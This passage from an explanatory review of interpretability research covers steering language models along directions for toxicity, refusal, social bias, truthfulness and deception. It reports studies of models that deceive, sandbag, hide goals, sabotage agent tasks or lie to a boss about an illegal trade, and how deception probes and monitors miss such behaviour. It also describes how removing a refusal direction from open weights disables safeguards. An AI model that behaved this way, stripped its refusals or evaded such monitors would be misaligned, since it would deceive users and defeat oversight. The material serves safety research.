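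A much simpler method, having the model examine its own answers for harm, did about as well on that model. Toxicity fell to 0.243 and perplexity stayed at 10.6. Self-examination uses the model's ability to recognise toxic text and needs no access to its activations. Here too the model had seen plenty of toxic text, so we can't tell how well a model that hadn't would judge its own answers.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, studied harmful requests instead of toxic prompts. In six Qwen and Llama models, they replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless version that differed in a few keywords, then measured how far the next-token prediction moved towards the one for the harmless version. Replacing late MLP blocks had the largest positive effect, and replacing most attention blocks had almost none. No small group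 of neurons had a significant effect by itself. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but the result fits at least as well with many neurons each having a small effect.

There is also a mathematical reason why DPO looks like steering. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation h with that token's output vector e. For a polite token and a toxic one, this gives

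log p(polite) − log p(toxic) = h · (e_polite − e_toxic)

Moving h along the difference between the two output vectors therefore widens the gap in favour of the polite token. *MetaSteer* approximates the whole effect of DPO as such a shift along one direction, but adds that a single direction can't capture behaviour that depends on context. The equation holds for any two tokens, so a developer can suppress particular words even if the model has no general concept of toxicity. A general representation would help steer the model away from toxicity in unfamiliar wording.

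### The refusal direction

Chat models usually refuse dangerous requests because post-training teaches them to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the activations behind this behaviour in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, just before the answer begins. They computed the difference of means at every layer and at each of these positions, then used 64 further instructions to choose the single best vector r. To induce refusal they added r at one layer. To prevent it they removed the component along r from every activation at every layer:

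x' = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

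Developers of open models can't prevent this, since anyone with the weights can build the same subtraction into them permanently. Arditi and colleagues did so and tested the modified models on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B complied with 79% of them. Llama-2 7B complied with 80%, but with only 23% when the conversation began with its standard system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines. Llama-2 70B complied with 63% without its system prompt and 4% with it, so removing one direction doesn't always disable every safeguard.

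Later work also indicates that the single direction is a simplification. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) applied a similar edit at one layer in each of three instruction-tuned models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. However, steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

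The refusal direction is a weak test of the exposure argument. A model can learn to write "I can't help with that" from examples in post-training, whether or not its pretraining text was harmful. Harmful pretraining text might still matter for deciding when to refuse. Harmful instructions in these datasets are mostly refused and harmless ones mostly answered, so the difference between their average activations reflects both the harmfulness of the instruction and the model's refusal.

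### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a separate refusal direction from the tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal directly, without reversing how the model classifies the instruction. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the refusal direction is a poor proxy for harmfulness, though researchers had often used it as one.

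According to the summary of this work in *Minionese* (2026), the separation also appears in some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which suppress the refusal while the activations still indicate that the request is harmful. In the 2026 experiment on OLMo, Qwen and Llama, probes for moral content likewise still scored 100% in all three models after the edit that removed refusal. A probe can keep a perfect score even after a representation has weakened considerably. But the researchers also tested the moral judgements in one model's answers, and these barely changed, at 0.73 against 0.75.

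*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Harm was detectable in the middle layers in English and several Indian languages, but the model refused more reliably in some languages than in others, so the failure was apparently in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

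The same study offers weak evidence for the graded version. The harm direction was longer in English than in any of the Indian languages (37.4 against 22 to 25), and probes were about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Training data usually contains far more English text, so these results are as expected if exposure sharpens a representation. However, a model trained on more English text handles nearly everything better in English, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of *harmful* English text.

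A harm direction can be useful for steering a model and still add little as a way to detect harm. A probe fitted to harmful and harmless instructions may respond mainly to words such as "bomb", as the early checkpoints of Olmo 3 did. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that detect harm from activations with the model's own behaviour, at the same false-alarm rate, and found that the monitors did no better. It also notes that activation probes generalise poorly.

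If recognition and refusal are separate, developers could try to tie them together. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without loss of general ability. This approach requires the model to be able to recognise harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) instead prunes the weights that generate harmful content.

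### What refusal steering acts on

A steering vector has an effect only if later parts of the network respond to it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this response in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

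They also obtained refusal vectors in three ways: by taking a difference of means, by training a vector to make refusals more likely, and by training one on preference pairs. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through nearly the same connections, overlapping by about 90% or more. Each vector still worked when restricted to the connections found for another, while a random set of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

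An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read from and determines what information to copy from them. Cheng and colleagues froze each part in turn at its unsteered values. Freezing the choice of tokens reduced the effect of steering by 8.8% on average, while freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%. Blocking the steering vector's direct route into the MLP layers reduced it by 45%. Steering towards refusal therefore mainly changes what information the heads copy, and barely changes which tokens they read from.

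Cheng and colleagues examined how attention heads transformed the vector and found tokens related to both refusal ("never", "forbidding") and harm ("malignant", "subversive"). In some cases, the raw vector had no readable meaning, and these tokens appeared only after a head had transformed it. The researchers could also set 85% to 96% of the vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

Several different vectors can trigger refusal, so no single direction seems indispensable. But all of them depend on connections formed during training, which makes those connections more relevant than any particular vector to the strict version of the claim. The same vectors might do nothing useful in a model without such connections. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and they note that other concepts may work differently.

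### Projecting out gender

The subtraction that removes refusal predates chat models. In *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used it on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", extracted their main common direction g, and subtracted the component along g from words that ought to be neutral. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated analogies to be gender stereotypes before the change, and 6% afterwards.

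But the gender association remained in the rest of the vector. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is how closely a word relates to care work, with "nurse" at (0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.4, 0.6) and "captain" at (−0.5, −0.7). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.7). "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but the sign of the second coordinate still shows which words leaned female.

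Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the debiased embeddings still contained gender bias that the test along g no longer detected after a single projection. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender lean and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters, which matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on some of the edited vectors recovered the lean of other words with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

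One response is to repeat the procedure: train a new probe for gender, project out its direction, and continue until no linear probe succeeds. Each round removes another dimension, including whatever else the model stores there. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to do it in one step, which they describe in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that a linear probe can learn nothing about a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. For two groups with average activations that differ by d, it is enough to remove that difference:

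x' = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The fraction estimates how far x lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one has the smallest mean-squared effect on the activations. The guarantee covers linear probes trained with the usual loss functions. A more flexible classifier could still tell the groups apart if, for example, one group's activations were more spread out.

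The proof also implies that LEACE can't remove a prejudiced association with gender while keeping a true one, because both are differences between the groups' averages. Once LEACE makes those averages equal, they are equal along every direction, including those for facts that really do differ between the groups. For example, texts about women mention pregnancy more often than texts about men do, but after LEACE erases gender, the average reading along any pregnancy direction must be the same for both.

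### Steering large models against bias

Researchers have since applied similar edits to large models. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias, such as age, gender and race. They used BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question describes an old man and a young man in a shop and asks which of them couldn't use his phone. If the text doesn't include this information, the right answer is that we can't know.

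Steering improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, the source of the vectors, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, less than prompting, fine-tuning or a method that has the model correct its own bias. BBQ includes some questions whose text gives the answer. These are an important check because a model that always said "unknown" would look unbiased but be useless.

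In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants. A simple instruction to avoid bias worked in bare test prompts but failed once the prompts included details such as a company's name and culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and female over male applicants. A vector meant to counter traditional stereotypes might therefore have widened the gap. Karvonen and Marks instead set each activation's component along the race and gender directions to a neutral value. The gap typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss of general performance.

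An applicant's race and gender should make no difference in hiring, so a model doesn't need to represent them for that task, but it does for some others. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built 16,000 questions to test whether a model treats groups differently only when it should. Some have a right answer that depends on the group, such as one about the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women. Calling a girl a terrorist may also do less harm than calling a Muslim person one, and a model can judge that only if it represents both the group and the stereotype. Across ten models, they found that existing debiasing methods may backfire on questions where the group matters. A model that can't tell the groups apart would also fail those questions.

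People differ in which kinds of toxicity they mind most, and a single toxicity direction averages over those differences. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) estimated each person's sensitivities from their ratings of chatbot answers, then adjusted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to suit them. Activation steering brought the toxicity of the model's answers 34.6% closer to that of the answers people preferred. A prompt with instructions and examples brought it 47.4% closer, but it made the text milder for everyone and left the model with the lowest MMLU score of the methods tested. Steering changed the answers less but matched each person's sensitivities better. Results also varied between demographic groups, and in one case the intervention moved the answers further from what people preferred.

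Social bias therefore fits the exposure argument in a way that toxicity doesn't. Developers can imagine a model that has never seen an insult, but nobody would want one that had never seen the words "woman" or "Muslim", because it would need them to recognise discrimination and answer ordinary questions. The harm lies in an association between harmless concepts, which filtering can't isolate. If a corpus had 1,000 inoffensive sentences about nurses, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he", a toxicity filter would keep them all. Balancing the pronouns by deletion would mean discarding 800 sentences, most of what the corpus says about nurses. Adding more web text with the same ratio would preserve the imbalance, whereas changing "she" to "he" in 400 sentences would correct it and keep the rest of their content.

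## Deception and truthfulness directions found in trained models

A reader can usually tell from a sentence and its context whether it is an insult. Whether it is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes, which the sentence alone doesn't show. A probe trained to detect lying in a language model may therefore respond to any of three things: that a statement is false, that the model believes it to be false, or that the model intends to mislead someone. These often occur separately:

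| What the model does | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names last year's champion because its training data ended before the latest final | Yes | No | No |
| Says something untrue as the villain in a story that the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks out true facts that together give a wrong impression | No | No | Yes |
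| Denies having a goal, so that nobody will train it away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers usually treat a model as believing a claim if it consistently outputs that claim when the prompt gives it no reason to output something else.

### Steering towards true answers

The 2023 inference-time intervention (ITI) experiments dealt with false statements, whether or not the model believed them. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained probes on 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and steered three models towards the "true" side. The main score counts informativeness as well as truth, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always answering "I have no comment".

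| Model | Score without ITI | Score with ITI | Loss without ITI | Loss with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 2.16 | 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 2.56 | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 2.63 | 3.36 |

ITI greatly raised the scores of Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, but it also made them much worse at predicting the next token. The effect was especially large for Vicuna, where the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell from 7.2% to 3.5%. Putting a few example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt raised its score to 49.5%, more than ITI did, and using both raised it to 51.4%. ITI alone barely improved LLaMA's ability to rank true answers above false ones in the multiple-choice version of the test (25.7% before and 25.9% after).

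The same directions helped somewhat on questions unrelated to misconceptions. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 46.6% to 51.3% on a set of real Google queries. This suggests that the directions encode more than a list of common misconceptions. A second probe, forced to be at right angles to the first, still did better than chance, so the information about truth was not all in one direction.

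### Truth directions across topics and negation

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth direction found with one kind of statement works for others. They trained linear probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on other datasets. The probes transferred better in larger models and when the training set paired statements with their opposites. Probes for how plausible a text is did worse than chance where true statements tended to be less plausible than false ones, so the truth probes must have used something other than plausibility.

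Negation has caused more trouble. Probes trained on affirmative sentences such as "Paris is in France" have often failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined this layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost all true sentences as false and almost all false ones as true.

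A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a true sentence without "not" shifts the activation by (g, p) and a false one shifts it by (−g, −p). The first coordinate is a general truth direction, while the second reverses when the sentence is negated, so a true negated sentence gives (g, −p). A probe trained only on sentences without "not" has weights proportional to (g, p), and its score for the true negated sentence is

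g × g + p × (−p) = g² − p²

If p is larger than g, the score is negative and the probe classifies the sentence as false. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the general direction accounted for about 0.10 of the truth-related variance and the reversing one for about 0.38. Taking these as g² and p² gives a score of −0.28. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, which gives a score of about zero. In the middle layers the general direction accounted for more of the variance than the reversing one, and the probe worked on both types of sentence.

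Studies that look at a single layer can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the choice of model matters more than the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues found that, even in the best layers, probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require several steps of counting or arithmetic. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements worked in short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly in longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation helped considerably.

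The models have learned facts such as which country Paris is in, so the false statements in these experiments are also ones the models represent as false. The probes could be detecting either whether a statement is actually false or whether the model represents it as false.

### Detecting an intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the intention to deceive instead. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, both examples in each training pair used the same true statement as the model's answer, such as one that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discarded the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe saw the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that would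 make the statement true or false.

They then applied the probe to more realistic scenarios. In one, a model acting as a trading bot buys shares on an illegal tip and has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in both scenarios. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

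A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment for *Did you lie?* and found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the method called for each answer's average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a set of role-play scenarios, down from 96%. If 20 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 15 and raise about 100 false alarms.

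The probe also sometimes responded to completely honest answers, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same method in Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, where its AUROC averaged only 0.689. It did worst on questions about known facts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that first elicits a model's belief and then pressures it to say something else. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

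Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out why some perform better than others. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across ten datasets, and picking the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. But probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Either the model represents different kinds of deception along different directions, or each dataset contains its own cues that have little to do with deception.

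### Honesty and obedience

A probe trained on instructed lies may learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that could separate different instructions even when the model's answer made no claim that could be true or false. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. That result covers only small models prompted to lie, so the probe may have detected the instruction as well as the lie.

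von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on this point. They asked three models factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could score well here by recognising the character from the prompt. So they repeated the test with the true and the false answer both placed after the same character prompt.

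Another test paired true answers that disobeyed the prompt with false answers that obeyed it. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" was correct but broke the formatting rule, while "[11]" was wrong but followed it. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranked every true answer as more truthful than every false one.

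| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions, true statements only | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
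| The same, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes nearly always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. A model trained to be honest disobeys its training when it lies, so lying and disobedience usually occur together, and a probe can't separate them unless its training examples do. The last probe is the researchers' own, and they built its training set to separate the two, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its high score on the character prompts is better evidence, because its training set didn't include those characters.

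These results don't mean that the models lacked a representation of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a score below chance doesn't show that the information has disappeared. One model produced all the scores in the table, and a single linear probe could recover the truth almost perfectly.

### Disputes about the labels

All these scores depend on labeling correctly which answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may do so automatically, as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to.

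Role-play makes it harder to label answers as deceptive or honest. In one MASK question, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks the agent whether some documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, which counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. But its answer also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

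A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think its claim to be Qwen may then be sincere. In another test, a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the plan, but its answer would be labeled a lie in a dataset that recorded only the letter.

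Checks on existing labels support these doubts. When Cooney and colleagues had a model review Llama's answers to questions of this type in a widely used collection, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, changed about a quarter of their labels after a similar review. They put models under 12 kinds of pressure and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Part of the problem may be that a model doesn't always have access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, models chose wrong answers because a star marked them, then gave false explanations that didn't mention the star, possibly without representing them as false.

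### Models that hide something

To get clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a belief or habit. One of them believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. In the reasoning it writes before answering, it states that it knows.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe did badly on these models. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the choice of threshold. The balanced accuracy of a probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

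Newer probes do much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, mostly ones in which an answer contradicts something established earlier. This avoids much of the labelling problem, because the answer can be identified as false from the conversation. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven of the type that Cooney and colleagues had trained. On five of the eight, AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The models' denials of having a goal looked the same whether or not they had it, so the text alone could not have revealed which denials were lies.

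They also tested large open models working as agents. Some agents had secret instructions to sabotage a task, and the best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Another test used politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. No experimenter had trained or told these models to lie. All the probes scored at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

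On the models with hidden goals, however, the probes (median 0.908) did no better than comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied (median 0.913). Another model secretly promoted a cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, perhaps because the model "believes" it has the goal only while talking to business customers. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe for deceptive intent similarly distinguished one trained model from the original but missed another, since a model that sincerely thinks its harmful conduct is right has no lie to detect.

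The best of the new probes combine activations from many layers and tokens, and one is a small transformer. Their success therefore doesn't show that a model has a single direction developers could use to steer it towards honesty.

### Steering towards honesty

Several groups have tried to find a direction for deception or truthfulness in trained models. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering over many layers, with its strength following a bell curve. On the MASK honesty benchmark, this made six of seven models more honest than no steering or single-layer steering. In two models, they also compared ways of distributing the same total strength, and the bell curve did better than an even or random distribution.

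*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one honesty direction worked in four settings, where the bad behaviour came from the prompt, fine-tuning or incentives in the environment. Steering preserved the models' general ability but made them repeat themselves more in long conversations. A direction taken from a trusted version of a model still worked after further fine-tuning. This is consistent with the finding that DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors almost unchanged.

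Other attempts at steering have been less successful. Earlier work cited in that paper found that steering improved honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning worked better. The paper attributes the difference largely to the choice of layer and the examples used to compute the direction. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a pilot experiment that steered honest models along a dishonesty direction had negligible or inconsistent effects.

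The published gains in MASK scores also don't show whether steering made the model less willing to deceive real users. If the model treats a MASK prompt as fiction, steering might raise its score only by making it step out of character.

### Why exposure is harder to test for lying

All these models learned from text full of lies. To study toxicity, researchers can start from a filtered corpus and add posts from 4chan, but no comparable corpus exists without lies, because they appear in novels, court reports, political news and history. Filtering them out would also require knowing what each speaker believed, since "I was at home all evening" may be an honest answer in one document and a false alibi in another. Deleting every document that involves deception would remove much of what a model could learn about people's beliefs and motives. If the resulting model were hard to steer towards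 honesty, we couldn't tell whether it lacked a representation of lying or just modelled people poorly.

Toy models are a more promising place to look. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which helped it predict what would come next. If large models learn in the same way, whether they learn this distinction depends partly on how falsehoods are distributed in the training text. The distinction would do little to improve prediction if the text contained no falsehoods or if they were scattered at random. Researchers could vary both the amount and the clustering of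 falsehoods in synthetic text, although this would test a representation of truth and not of the intention to deceive.

Comparisons between existing models can't replace such an experiment. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models. This fits the graded version of the claim, but more capable models also differ in size, training methods and the rest of their training data. Better representations also may not lead to better behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

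Developers can filter out a narrower category of training data, such as stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A model trained without them would still learn about lying from Othello and from reports of financial fraud. Training such a model could show whether reading about deceptive AI makes a model more likely to deceive, but not whether a model with no representation of deception could be steered away from deceiving.

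## Whether steering depends on the model's own direction

Every model discussed so far was trained on text about insults, crimes and lies, so experiments on them can't show directly what steering would do in a model that wasn't. Researchers can still use trained models to test the argument for the strict version of the claim. Its premises are that steering a model away from a concept requires a direction for that concept, and that a model has such a direction only if it encodes the concept. If both premises are true, nobody can steer a model away from a concept it doesn't encode.

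Activation steering, unlike word filters and written instructions, needs a direction by definition. In the loosest sense, a direction doesn't require the model to encode the concept, since an experimenter can add any list of 2,304 numbers to the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B. The premise must therefore be about directions that have the right effect. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding such a direction should induce or strengthen the behaviour, and removing the component along it should suppress the behaviour. Removal clearly depends on the model, since there is nothing to remove if no component of the activations varies with toxicity. It is less clear that addition does, because, as the equation from *MetaSteer* showed, a vector can make a particular swearword less likely whether or not the model has a general concept of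 toxicity. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is unclear exactly why activation steering works, so theory alone can't settle the question.

### Predicting where steering works

Billa provides the most direct evidence that steering depends on what the model encodes. His Linear Accessibility Profile is a set of measurements that predicts whether a steering vector will work, and at which layer, before anyone tries it. The main measurement takes the last step of the network, which turns the final activation into a score for every token, and applies it early:

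A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top-scoring token in W · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that produces the token scores. One of the prompts is "Paris is the capital of", whose correct answer is "France". If the correct country gets the top score at layer 20 for 30 of 100 such prompts, A_lin(20) is 0.3.

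The other main measurement, A_mlp, first lets a small trained network f correct the activation, replacing h with h + f(h). It can find information that is present in a form the output step can't yet read. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", A_mlp was already 0.91 at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, where A_lin was still zero. From the two measurements, Billa derives three cases:

- If A_mlp is low, the layer doesn't represent the concept, and no steering method can work there.
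- If A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, the concept is present, but a difference-of-means vector will fail. Nonlinear methods might succeed.
- If A_lin is high, a difference-of-means vector will work.

A_lin is linked to steering because the output step is roughly linear. The scores for h + d are approximately the scores for h plus the scores for d, so adding d favours a word only if d gives that word a high score.

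To test the prediction, Billa built 25 sets of prompts. Each set had two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 88 prompts per answer. For each set, he computed the difference of means at every layer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and measured the rise in the target word's probability. He could evaluate 23 or 24 sets on each of five models. The rank correlation between the highest A_lin and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B.

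| Possible answers | Highest A_lin | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

"Even" and "odd" are an exception that fits the explanation, because when Billa applied the output step to the steering vector, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". The choice of layer also mattered. A vector meant to turn London into Paris had no effect at Gemma's middle layer, where A_lin was zero, but at layer 22 it led the model to continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

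### What a score of zero means

These correlations partly reflect concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among the sets with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

For harmful concepts, the more serious limit is that all these tasks require a one-word answer. A_lin for "dangerous" and "safe" is zero if neither word ever gets the top score among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens when it is the right answer. Yet both words certainly appear in the web text a model is trained on, as do "ancient" and "modern". Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity in this model by subtracting a probe's direction, although toxicity is a different concept from danger. So a low A_lin shows that the model isn't about to output a particular word, not that it lacks the concept.

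The claim that no method can work depends on A_mlp, and the evidence for it is thinner. Billa reports A_mlp for five broader groups of tasks in Gemma, including arithmetic and geography. At the best layer, it was at least 0.63 for every group, so none of them showed a concept missing from the whole model. He also steered only with differences of means, so he inferred the claim about all methods from a probe's failure. The closest case to a missing concept was arithmetic in Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, neither of which is a transformer. Both got every sum wrong and had an A_lin of zero, but Billa left steering them for future work.

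Billa also reports that a linear probe scored above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This seems to be weak evidence that a model can encode a concept without being steerable along it. The probe seems to have sorted prompts by whether their answer was "November", which was true of only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts, so a probe that always output "no" would have scored about 98%.

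He also compared five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus. The number of concepts with an A_lin above 0.1 rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 of 23 in the largest. So a concept's frequency in the training text, which the earlier fact-counting study linked to linear structure, can't be the only thing that determines whether a simple vector works.

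### When the extracted direction is at fault

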